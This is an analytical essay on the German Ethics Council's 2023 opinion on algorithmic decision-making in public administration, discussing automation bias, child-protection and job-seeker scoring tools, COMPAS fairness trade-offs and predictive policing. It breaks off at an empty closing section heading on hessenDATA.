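# The German Ethics Council's "Mensch und Maschine" on algorithmic decision-making in public administration

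## What did the German Ethics Council examine, and by what standard did it judge?

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body of experts that advises Germany's parliament, government and public on ethical questions, especially in medicine, science and technology. On 20 March 2023 it published *Mensch und Maschine* (*Humans and Machines*), an opinion of about 400 pages on artificial intelligence (AI). One chapter covers public administration, particularly software that helps officials decide who gets state support, how closely to supervise someone on probation, or where the police should expect a burglary. The Council proposed a test for each use of such software instead of a single verdict on all of it, named two conditions under which it would welcome the software, and argued that part of legal decision-making has to stay with people.

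### The making of the opinion

Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag (the federal parliament), asked the Council for the opinion in October 2020, as Buyx recalled in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023), the published statements from the opinion's launch. Two parliamentary study commissions had been working on AI and on vocational training in the digital economy. Schäuble wanted the Council to add a more basic, interdisciplinary account of the ethical relation between humans and machines.

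Alena Buyx chaired the Council at the time. Judith Simon led the working group, with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin as her deputy, according to the German Ethics Council's press release (2023). The group took technical advice early, at a public hearing in February 2021 whose transcript appeared as *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021). In 2023 the Council had 22 members, from law, theology, philosophy, medicine and the natural sciences. They included Helmut Frister, a legal scholar who later became chair.

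The Council examined four fields: medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. It chose them partly because AI use varied widely among them. Within administration, it concentrated on social services and policing, where a single decision can seriously affect someone's life.

Most people deal with the state through the tax office, the residents' register or the youth office rather than through ministers or judges, and the Council calls administration the state power that people experience directly. It also rejects the view that officials merely carry out what parliament has already settled. Because statutes are general, officials have considerable room for judgement when applying them to particular cases. They must decide what is proportionate, what a vague legal term covers, or how much risk is tolerable, and the law sometimes gives them further decisions to make themselves.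 Software used in these decisions therefore affects more than how quickly they are made. The Council thinks the acceptance of democracy depends on an administration that citizens can understand and regard as legitimate.

### Software that decides and software that advises

The Council uses the term "ADM system" for software that makes an administrative decision or prepares one, for instance by giving a person a risk score. ADM stands for either "algorithmic" or "automated" decision-making. The Council points out that both versions suggest a machine that decides alone, but these systems are often used for decision support, where the system supplies a forecast, a category or a recommendation and an official formally keeps the final decision.

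European data protection law already distinguishes decisions based solely on automated processing, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts, from decisions a person makes with a machine's recommendation. The Council doubts that the distinction is so clear in practice, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

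In 2023 the Council found that algorithmic decision-making systems were spreading in many countries but were still rare in German administration. Austria and Poland had used software to rate jobseekers' prospects. Authorities in England, France and the Netherlands used it to check or award benefits, and Finland and Spain had tried predictive analysis in care and welfare. The Council's introductory examples from Germany are modest. ALLEGRO, a program of the Federal Employment Agency, calculates Arbeitslosengeld II, a means-tested unemployment benefit. JUS-IT in Hamburg coordinates social services and handles the billing. As described, neither program forecasts what a person will do, and most of the Council's worries are about such forecasts. The Council added that several systems for German social services were being introduced, tested or prepared.

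The state has clearly moved towards using more AI since then, but how far is much less clear. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Der Staat im digitalen Dialog* (2025) describes AI as increasingly changing how the state deals with citizens and companies, partly through automated procedures and data analysis. In November 2026 the federal government's AI task force presented its first joint roadmap. Menzel's *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* (2026) reports that the roadmap aims to bring the technology into broad use and to advance the economy, science and the state by 2030. Both descriptions would fit an administration that had added chat assistants and online forms but used software to prepare no more decisions about people than before. They are therefore weak evidence that the Council's description of such use as "rare" is out of date, though they are good evidence that the government wants it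 to become more common.

The AI Act, a European Union regulation that was still a proposal when the Council wrote, became law in 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets duties for those it classes as high-risk, including several police applications and systems that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. The adopted Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

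### The test of authorship

The Council's standard rests on a concept it calls authorship (Autorschaft), a person's capacity to act on their own reasons and answer for what they do. It counts behaviour as action only if someone intends it, directs it at a purpose and controls it. People experience themselves and one another as the originators of such actions, and this is the basis of autonomy, which means following maxims one has set for oneself. A person who obeys an authority or a tradition can still be an author if they can take a position towards it, whether they resist it, overcome it or give in. Software changes things in the world but has no intentions, so on this account it does not act and nobody can hold it responsible.

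The Council's test is therefore whether delegating a task to a machine, up to the point where the machine replaces people, expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action.

A system can expand one person's authorship while reducing another's. Managers exercise their own authorship when they decide to introduce a system. For the Council, the central ethical question is how that decision affects others, above all the people the system helps make decisions about. Suppose a benefits office buys software that marks suspicious applications. The caseworker gets through the files faster and has better information, but an applicant whom the software wrongly marks may wait weeks for rent money and not know why. The software has expanded the caseworker's authorship and reduced the applicant's. Simon made the same point in the Council's press release, saying that one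 has to identify for whom the scope for action widens and for whom it narrows.

Some losses come from an open decision to delegate, while others happen gradually. The Council describes how an organisation becomes dependent on a system, how people adjust to the presets they work with, and how older ways of doing things disappear, so that a person without a smartphone cannot use an ordinary service. It concedes that these gradual changes are hard to prove and may be hard to reverse by the time there is evidence of them.

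The authorship test has an obvious weakness as a guide to decisions, because it does not specify how to weigh gains against losses. It does not settle whether to use a system that helps officials a great deal but severely burdens a few claimants. Not every loss is a reason to object, either. The Council accepts that doctors may do well to rely on partly automated diagnosis if this prevents errors, even though their own scope for action shrinks. Its judgment therefore depends partly on something besides authorship, in this case the patient's health.

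The Council says that no general weighting exists and that one has to judge each use in its context, with particular regard for vulnerable and disadvantaged groups. In social services, better professional decisions usually give the people who receive help more room to shape their lives, and the Council calls this the decisive measure of how good an intervention is. That comes close to ranking the claimant's authorship above the caseworker's convenience. A similarly explicit ranking would have been useful for the police, where the person under suspicion and the possible victim both have claims and the officer's interests matter least.

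### Two conditions for a welcome

Despite the dangers the chapter lists, the Council considers the use of ADM systems "in principle" welcome, because they can quickly draw on large amounts of data and give officials a better basis for decisions. It sets two conditions. The responsible official must keep the final decision, for example on the amount of a benefit or the likelihood that an offender will reoffend. The system must also serve to expand human authorship, not merely to make the authority more efficient or to save staff.

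A service instruction can easily require that an official keep the final decision, but it is difficult to confirm that this happens in practice. The Council warns that habit, overload and pressure to decide can lead officials to adopt results without reflection, until the technical system in effect makes the decision. It asks for empirical monitoring once a system is in use. An authority that meets the requirement when it introduces a system may no longer meet it two years later, even if its rules haven't changed. A signature on the form proves very little, so checking compliance requires evidence of what officials do, such as how often they depart from the recommendation and whether they have time to read the file.

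The condition about purpose raises a different difficulty, because outsiders cannot observe an authority's motives. The word "merely" matters here, since the Council does not object to efficiency as such and lists it among the advantages of these systems. Most authorities that buy software will cite both better decisions and lower costs. But outsiders can observe how an authority uses the hours it saves. If caseworkers have more time for each family, the stated aim of better decisions is plausible. If the authority cuts posts in line with the forecast savings and the caseload per official stays the same, it needs other evidence that it has expanded anyone's authorship. The Council does not propose this check, but without something like it the condition would exclude almost nothing.

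### The argument for a limit on automation

The Council argues that even a system that met both conditions would face a limit in principle. It calls German law deontological, meaning that the law is built on rights and duties and that what is lawful does not depend only on which outcome is best. Consequences still matter, since an authority examining proportionality must compare effects to find the mildest means that achieves the aim. But a lawful decision also depends on who has which rights, and on weighing them in a conflict without reducing anyone's unconditional claim to protection to an item in a calculation of overall benefit. Such conflicts between norms cannot be eliminated, and quantitative calculation cannot fully resolve them. The remaining evaluation requires human judgement, in which people put forward arguments and counterarguments and then decide. The Council concludes that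 there is an "ultimate limit" to turning ethical and legal decisions into algorithms, but it does not object to automating parts of the process.

Two claims are folded together here, and they need different support.

One is about rights. The state may not trade certain protections for better results overall. For example, the German constitution guarantees a subsistence minimum. An authority might help more people in total if it withdrew support from a few with poor prospects and spent the money on training many others, but the few keep their claim however large the gain. This prohibition does not depend on the state of technology. It applies equally to a human official and a program, and a programmer can write it into software as a fixed constraint. It rules out a certain kind of goal, but does not by itself rule out using a machine.

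The other claim is that only humans can weigh protected rights when they collide, and this one does depend on what AI can do. The Council argues for it mostly in an earlier chapter, on reason. It says there that in an algorithmic procedure, the relation between rule and case is fixed in advance. In a heuristic procedure, such as applying the law, deciding the case helps to determine what the rule means, so nobody can know beforehand which rule the case falls under. Following Kant, the Council attributes the search for the fitting rule to reflective judgement, which belongs to practical reason, and it denies that software has practical reason.

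That explains well why a checklist cannot replace a judge. It applies better to software that follows written rules than to a language model, which learns from text and can set out the considerations on both sides of a legal dispute. The Council would reply that the model only simulates deliberation. But *Humans and Machines* (2023), its official English summary, says only that AI systems "that exist to date, at least" lack the understanding and intentionality that judgement requires.

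The members disagreed about how much that qualification matters. According to a footnote in the full text, the majority regards the basic difference between humans and machines as categorical, so that no technical progress can overcome it. A minority regards it as a finding about present technology and, at most, the near future. Buyx took the majority's view at the launch, answering with a plain no when asked whether future machines could act intentionally in the full sense. The footnote does not discuss administration, but on the minority's reading, the claim that only humans can weigh rights should be re-examined as the technology changes, while the ban on trading rights away would still hold.

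German administrative law sets a similar limit in practice, without resolving the philosophical question. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, had already argued against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered the accuracy of decisions, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to third parties, and found that none of them justifies such a right. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, where calibration means that forecasts match the frequency of outcomes across many cases. The Council's argument can be used to answer Huq, because a person with an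 unconditional claim can be wronged by a forecast that is right on average. Simon gave an example at the press conference: if software predicts with 99 per cent probability that someone will offend, nobody can know whether that person belongs to the remaining one per cent.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because an experienced probation officer's forecast has the same gap. Simon's example is a reason to limit what the state may do to someone based on any prediction, but it does not show that a human should make the prediction.

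One could also defend the limit by appealing to responsibility. Nida-Rümelin said at the launch that people can use machines but cannot hand their responsibility over to them or share it with them. This seems right, and it would remain true even if machines improved a great deal. But the Council also discusses fully automated administrative action, for which it requires a responsible authority that citizens can identify, object to and take to court. An authority can meet this requirement without an official weighing each case. To show that someone must weigh each case, the Council still needs its claim about human judgement, on which its members were divided.

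## Does algorithmic advice help or harm people who depend on social services?

The case for using software in social services is that it could improve caseworkers' judgement. Caseworkers often rely on intuition in decisions about family support, child protection or probation, even where a more standardised procedure would be possible. Experience and discussion with colleagues improve that intuition, but the Council cites many studies in which statistical methods did clearly better, especially at predicting how much danger a person faces or poses to others. It concludes that professions meant to help people must not neglect this advantage.

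The methods discussed in "Mensch und Maschine" are mostly actuarial, roughly like those insurers use. Researchers count how often an outcome followed certain circumstances in past cases, give each circumstance a weight, and test the resulting formula in validation studies. Newer pattern-recognition models adjust as data come in. Part of the advantage is probably consistency, since a formula gives the same file the same score every time.

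A more accurate forecast of danger at home doesn't settle whether to take a child into care. Removal may protect the child from violence, but it also separates the child from people it is attached to. The Council therefore describes a conflict between two interests of the same child, not only between child and parents. A risk score estimates the danger at home but not the harm that removal would do.

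### Two child-protection tools

The Council's favourable example comes from the Netherlands, where researchers began in the late 2000s to test the California Family Risk Assessment, an American instrument, on Dutch families. It combines ten items that indicate future neglect with ten for future abuse. Some concern housing or earlier danger to the child, but many concern the parents' mental health, addiction or strictness, or whether they justify abuse. The Council reports "considerable" accuracy in spotting danger early but gives no figure, so it is unclear from its account how much better the instrument did than Dutch caseworkers. Several items also depend on someone having talked to the parents.

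The Council's unfavourable example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Relying on earlier critical research, the Council called this tool and a similar model from New Zealand too imprecise, or even plainly distorting and discriminatory, because of faulty data. It was wary of predictors such as receiving welfare, being a single parent or having had earlier contact with a child protection agency. Earlier contact may have resulted from a neighbour's malicious report, and a formula that counts it as a warning sign lets that report influence later decisions.

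When someone reports a concern about a child, the Allegheny software links public records on everyone named in the report, including child protection, court and jail records, but leaves out their race. For each child in the household, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The call screener sees only the highest result, on a scale from 1 to 20. If a score exceeds 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the system recommends an investigation by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the score plays no part in those cases.

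Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They counted a false negative when the county did not investigate and a child from the report entered foster care within six months. By one of their two definitions, a false positive was an investigation that confirmed no allegation. Both became rarer:

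| Share of neglect reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, white children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| False negatives, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| False positives, white children | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| False positives, Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Before the county adopted the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. The gap narrowed most among the reports with the highest scores, where investigation is the default. Differences between individual screeners also shrank.

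There are reasons to be cautious about the study. Two of its three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, helped to develop the tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019). The overall racial gap in investigations fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, although the improvement among the highest scores lasted. A more fundamental problem is that the study measures danger by whether a child later entered foster care, which officials and courts decide. If they remove poor families' children too readily, a formula that predicts removals well will seem to predict danger better than it does. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence them directly, but this does not remove the problem.

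A randomised trial avoids this problem by measuring hospital stays, which are not judgements by the youth office. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Grimon and Mills (2022) gave child protection workers in another setting access to a risk score at random, and that fewer children were then in hospital with injuries. Only 4 per cent of the children in the study were Black, so it is weak evidence about race, but it is the best evidence available here on safety.

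These results make the Council's verdict on Allegheny look too harsh, at least for the tool as the county uses it. The Council's doubts about the predictors are reasonable, but before 2016 the screeners could consult much the same records, with little guidance on how to weigh them, and they made more mistakes.

### Do officials follow the machine too readily?

Suppose a German youth office introduces a risk score that performs well for a year. A caseworker with too many files notices that accepting the score takes no time, while departing from it means gathering evidence and writing a justification. She also knows that if she accepts a low score and the child comes to harm, she can point to the software, but if she overrides a high score and the child comes to harm, the mistake is hers alone. After a while, although she still signs every decision, she opens each file with the score already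 in mind and notices mainly what fits it.

The Council lists fear of legal trouble and the extra work of dissent as causes of automation bias, in addition to habit and overload. It expects this bias to be strongest when the forecast is uncertain and the consequences are serious, because people then like to pass on responsibility. It also concedes that officials followed rigid routines long before software was introduced, and that a good system can disrupt those routines by drawing attention to a complicated case in time.

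The experimental evidence is less alarming. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments about the employment of Dutch schoolteachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The experiments showed no automation bias, including among the 1,345 civil servants in the third. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show that pattern, but they may have been unusually alert because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

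These experiments test whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert. Someone who accepted advice from both without thinking would show no automation bias by that measure, but applicants would still have good reason to object to such decisions. Hypothetical decisions in a survey also leave out most of what worries the Council, such as habits formed over months and supervisors who ask caseworkers why they disagreed with the algorithm.

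Figures from real offices reflect those pressures but are harder to interpret. In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Staff changed the result in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. A computer is unlikely to forecast people's working lives with so few errors, so the low rate suggests that the officials' final say meant little. It does not show which of the causes named by the Council was responsible, or whether more overrides would have given better results.

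In Allegheny, a technical fault led the software to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), whose study Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise, found that screeners had generally moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but followed the incorrect ones less often. The screeners could check the scores against the allegation and the family's records. Automation bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on working conditions, because officials need time and an independent source of information to notice a bad recommendation.

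### Austria's AMS algorithm

The Austrian job-seeker model is the Council's main example of software that harms the people it is supposed to serve. The Public Employment Service (Arbeitsmarktservice, AMS) began developing it in 2016 and planned to make its use compulsory for advisers from January 2021. Its official name is AMAS, but in public debate it is called the AMS algorithm.

The model estimates how likely a job seeker is to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, lists the inputs: age group, gender, nationality (by group of states), education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, regional labour market and length of the current case. The model leaves out motivation, addiction, debts and housing. It has only three levels of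 education, the highest being a school-leaving diploma, so the adviser has to take account of any more detailed qualification.

The result places each person in one of three groups. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report on the later litigation, describes what followed from each:

| Forecast | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| High chances | Quick placement in a job |
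| Medium chances | Intensive support, with all services available |
| Low chances | 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

An adviser could move someone to another group but, according to the Council, had to record and justify the change. An adviser who kept the group the computer had assigned did not have to explain why.

The Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment studied the system in 2020 and concluded, in the Council's summary, that it followed the values and aims of a restrictive fiscal policy. The Council agreed, calling the system anything but neutral and directly opposed to help that starts from individual need. This criticism concerns the employment service's use of the forecast more than the forecast itself. The service could have used the same calculation to reserve the most expensive training for people with the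 lowest chances. Giving it to the middle group makes sense as a way to get the most jobs per euro, if the training really works best there, but much less sense as a way to help those who need it most. Choosing between these aims was a political decision, and an adviser who accepted a "low" result applied that decision without having to defend it.

The exclusion was narrower than some of the criticism suggests, since people in the lowest group would have kept access to most measures. But specialised retraining may be the only measure that would change the forecast for a 52-year-old with a bad back whose trade has disappeared.

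The legal dispute was about whether the service was allowed to run the system at all. On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority feared that advisers would routinely adopt the score because consultations had become shorter, so that the software would in effect decide. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that the internal rules left the decision to advisers, and that whether the service enforced those rules was a matter for other proceedings. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that judgment in December 2023.

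On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the employment service. According to PPC Land, the court relied on the compulsory personal interview, training about factors the model misses, and monitoring meant to reveal advisers who simply accepted its results. It saw no indication that advisers would still treat the score as decisive. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had already been required to delete the system's data and that the project has ended permanently.

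The court's reasoning is good evidence that the written safeguards were serious, but weak evidence against automation bias. Compulsory use never began, so the court had to predict how advisers would behave under a full caseload, and the Polish figure is a reason to doubt such a confident prediction.

### What happens to the conversation

Under German social law, officials should work out with each person what help they need. When a youth office examines whether a child is in danger, for instance, it has to involve the parents and the child. The Council values these conversations because they bring out facts that no file contains and let people experience that their views and efforts count. Without that experience, the Council argues, even money or services quickly lose their effect.

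The AMS case shows how a score could damage this. An adviser learns about debts, housing problems and loss of motivation by asking, and the model leaves all of them out. The adviser did have to interview the job seeker and record any disagreement between them about the job seeker's chances. But an interview that starts from "low chances" is likely to become a discussion of whether the label is right instead of what the person wants to do next, and a discouraged job seeker may well accept the label. The Council sees a related danger in probation, where officers who focus on a risk profile may put more effort into controlling someone than into helping them return to ordinary life.

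In Recommendation 8, the Council says that ADM systems in social services must not undercut or displace professional standards such as joint diagnosis and joint planning of help. Authorities must also prevent coarse groupings from replacing an assessment of individual need. The Council warns that outside interests in reducing danger and saving costs could weaken that assessment. The three Austrian groups, one of which is denied certain training, are close to a textbook case of what the recommendation is meant to prevent.

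It does not rule out every score. In Allegheny, the score influences only whether someone visits the family. The investigator who then talks to parents and teachers works in another office and doesn't know the score. A job centre could adopt part of this arrangement by having advisers talk to the client and write down their own assessment before they see the computer's. This would take longer, and many authorities hope to save time.

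### Should officials have to justify agreeing?

Recommendation 2 calls for technical and organisational measures that make it harder for officials to follow an algorithm's advice unthinkingly. As one possibility, the Council wants authorities to examine requiring officials to give reasons when they follow the advice, rather than when they depart from it. Officials using the AMS system had to justify departures, so the proposal would remove one of the main incentives to agree.

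Whether decisions would improve depends on which recommendations officials reject. In an invented example, a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an official overrides 20 of its recommendations. If 8 of the overrides correct an error and 12 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the number of right answers falls to 80 + 8 − 12 = 76. Overrides help only if more than half of them correct errors, which here means at least 11 of the 20.

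That standard is hard to meet. An official who chose 20 cases to override at random would catch 4 errors on average and end up with 68 right answers. The official in the example is twice as good as chance at finding the model's mistakes and still makes the results worse. Improving on a model by overriding it is easier when the model is less accurate. If it were right in only 60 of 100 cases, 20 random overrides would catch 8 errors on average, and an official with a little skill could do some good.

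The Council's case for software rests on evidence that statistical prediction is more reliable than professional intuition. Yet its description of the reversed duty suggests that officials might justify accepting a recommendation by citing their own intuitive forecast, or one they have discussed with colleagues. The less reliable method would then be used to check the more reliable one. The reversed duty also conflicts with the design in Allegheny, where a decision not to investigate a high-scoring report needs a supervisor's approval. The fall in false negatives there came mainly from high-scoring reports.

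The proposal is easier to defend if officials use it to add information rather than to reweigh the same facts. If an adviser knows that a job seeker has just found childcare and the model lacks that information, an override on that ground has a good chance of being right. This makes recommendation 5 more important than it first appears. Under it, people who use these systems need to understand the systems' limits and possible distortions as well as how to operate them. Such training can show officials where the forecast is likely to be wrong, even if it can't make them better forecasters in general.

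Counting errors equally is also a simplification. If missing a case of abuse is much worse than making an unnecessary visit, 8 corrections may outweigh 12 new mistakes. The consequences of agreeing with the algorithm matter for the same reason. Agreeing with a high score in Allegheny leads to a visit, while agreeing with a low score in Austria would have closed off training. The case for requiring reasons is stronger when agreement takes something away from the person.

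Even then, if officials had to give reasons only for agreeing with the system, an overworked official could avoid writing them by overriding it. If she went on agreeing in 80 cases out of 100, she would have to write 80 justifications instead of the 20 she previously wrote for overrides, and many would soon consist of the same sentence. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove the incentive to choose one for convenience. The value of this requirement would still need testing, which is difficult in job centres. If an adviser moves someone into a better group and that person finds work, the forecast may have been wrong, or the extra training may have helped.

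Article 14 of the AI Act is more cautious. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which comes close to recommendation 5. But the Act does not settle whether an official must justify agreement or dissent. For most systems it relies on awareness and the power to intervene, whereas under recommendation 2, arrangements should make thoughtless agreement difficult. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone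 acts on it. It is uncertain whether warnings alone help. The Council notes that one American tool for assessing offenders' risk already carries a warning, and that nobody had yet established whether the warning works.

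## When do risk predictions discriminate, and should the police use them?

Courts, prisons and probation services in several US states have used COMPAS to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The Council treats it as proven that COMPAS forecasts discriminated against Black people. That conclusion depends on using one of several measures of fairness, and police forces that make forecasts about people have to choose among the same measures.

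### How bias gets into a forecast

A system that learns from past cases reproduces their patterns. If officials treated one group more harshly, the system will too, and its results will look neutral because a computer produced them. The Council considers the data the most important source of algorithmic bias, but it also lists developers' choices as a source.

Risk predictions can discriminate because of the choice of target. Just as the Allegheny tool predicts removals instead of danger, a tool for predicting reoffending usually predicts a new arrest or charge. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the tool will rate that group as more dangerous. Who appears in the data also matters. Software trained mainly on pictures of light skin may miss skin cancer on dark skin.

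A prediction can still discriminate when a sensitive trait is left out of the data, because hobbies, shopping habits or an address can act as proxy variables that reveal someone's sex, religion or sexual orientation. The Council mentions, but does not settle, a legal dispute about whether using an address or social position in a crime forecast is discriminatory in itself, even when both are in fact associated with more crime. An authority that removed every such variable might have little data left to base its predictions on.

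Most of this discrimination is unintentional, so laws that require intent are hard to apply to it. Analysing the same data on past decisions may also reveal unequal treatment that nobody had documented.

Over-representation is a particular problem for the police. In the Council's example, software marks an area as high-risk because of past offences, so the police check people there more often and record more offences. Offences in low-risk areas may go unnoticed, so the next forecast is based on even more skewed data.

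Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, and each patrol uncovers 20 offences a year. With three patrols in the north and two in the south, the police record 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. If software then distributes patrols in proportion to recorded crime, next year's figures will be the same, which seems to confirm the forecast. If it instead sends four of the five patrols to the "high-risk" north, the figures become 80 and 20. This feedback loop is strongest for offences that the police discover themselves. Burglary victims usually report the crime whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the loop affects burglary forecasts less.

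### What ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS disagreed about

COMPAS combines 137 items and classifies people as low, medium or high risk. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It checked who faced a new charge within two years and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

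| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, pointed to the third. A medium or high score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants, so a judge who relied on it would not treat either group unfairly.

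The Council calls the forecasts discriminatory because Black people much more often received a wrongly negative forecast, while white people received wrongly positive ones. It gives no figures. It therefore assumes that a fair tool makes each kind of error equally often in both groups. By Northpointe's measure, the same forecasts were close to fair. Both sides could be right about the numbers because ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been rated high risk, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with a certain score went on to reoffend.

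### Why a tool cannot be fair in every sense

An invented example shows that better programming would not have ended the dispute. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first and 200 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 80 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
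| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

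The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in 2017. Let *r* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *p* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The false-positive rate *f* is then:

*f* = *c* × *r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

This gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.20 for the first group and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the second. If *r* differs between two groups, *c*, *p* and *f* cannot all be the same for both unless the tool produces no false accusations or catches nobody.

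Each way of equalising the two groups' false-positive rates has a drawback. If the rate in the first group were cut to 5 per cent and flags stayed as reliable as before, the tool could catch only 20 per cent of that group's reoffenders, or 100 people instead of 400. A stricter threshold would probably also make flags in that group more reliable, so the tool would miss fewer reoffenders than this, but flags would then no longer be equally reliable in both groups. The authority could instead accept a false-positive rate of 20 per cent in the second group, but that would put another 120 innocent people under suspicion without helping anyone in the first.

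In its ninth cross-cutting recommendation, the Council accepts that technology cannot satisfy all fairness goals at once. It concludes that choosing among them is an ethical and political decision that developers and others directly involved should not make alone. It wants suitable procedures and institutions to set the criteria democratically for each context and reconsider them when necessary, with special regard for the people most in need or most affected.

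This is right about who should decide, but it offers limited help with the decision. In policing, the people most affected include those wrongly suspected because of a forecast and those whom a missed offender would harm, and the two groups often live in the same streets. A majority vote is also a poor safeguard for a minority that bears most of the false positives, so the constitutional ban on discrimination has to limit what a majority may choose. Which error is worse depends largely on what happens to the people flagged. If they are detained longer, false positives deserve the most weight, which is a good reason to prefer the Council's measure for COMPAS. If they are offered therapy, missing someone may be the worse mistake.

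The example also assumes that the authority knows who reoffends. The Florida data include only new charges, so some of the measured difference between the groups may reflect where the police look for crime.

### What the German police forecast

Predictive policing aims to prevent crimes by forecasting where they will happen or who will commit them. In 2023, the Council found that German police mainly used place-based tools, mostly against burglary. It named five: PRECOBS, SKALA, KrimPro, PreMAP and KLB-operativ.

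PRECOBS uses the near-repeat method. After one burglary, others often soon follow nearby, so the software marks the surrounding area as a temporary risk zone where the police can send patrols. SKALA, which North Rhine-Westphalia's criminal police office developed, draws on broader theories of crime. One is that burglars weigh the drawbacks of a burglary against the gains, so the risk of burglary is higher in neighbourhoods where they can expect valuable loot.

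It is unclear how much crime these forecasts prevent. Even an accurate forecast can prevent crime only if the patrols it prompts deter offenders. The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated a PRECOBS trial in Baden-Württemberg and found that any effect was probably moderate and hard to separate from other influences. The state stopped using the program in 2019. The evaluation of SKALA's pilot phase was also inconclusive about whether the forecasts had reduced burglary. Burglaries fell across Germany after 2015, including in places without such software, so a local decline is weak evidence that the forecasts worked.

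Person-based tools carry greater risks for the individual. Since 2017, the Federal Criminal Police Office has used RADAR-iTE to analyse the behaviour of people from the militant Salafist scene and place them on a risk scale. Because attacks are rare, it is hard to test whether such a scale identifies the right people. The Passenger Data Act also lets the office automatically compare flight bookings with patterns that may indicate terrorism or other serious crime. The Council's examples include booking at short notice and paying in cash.

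When a crime is rare, false positives make up an especially large share of flags. If 100 out of a million passengers were planning a serious crime, a pattern that caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. This may be tolerable if an official only takes a second look at the booking, but not if every flag leads to questioning at the airport.

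The Council also counts hessenDATA as a person-based tool. Hesse's police have used it since 2017, and it runs on Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir. It combines police databases with telephone records, the contents of seized phones and information from social networks. DW reports that about 2,000 officers have access. A Hesse official told a hearing that the police arrested a man suspected of blowing up cash machines after the software showed a certain car near several crime scenes. As described, the software searched for connections between past crimes and did not predict anything. It can still intrude on people's privacy without giving anyone a risk score.

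### The judgment on hessenDATA

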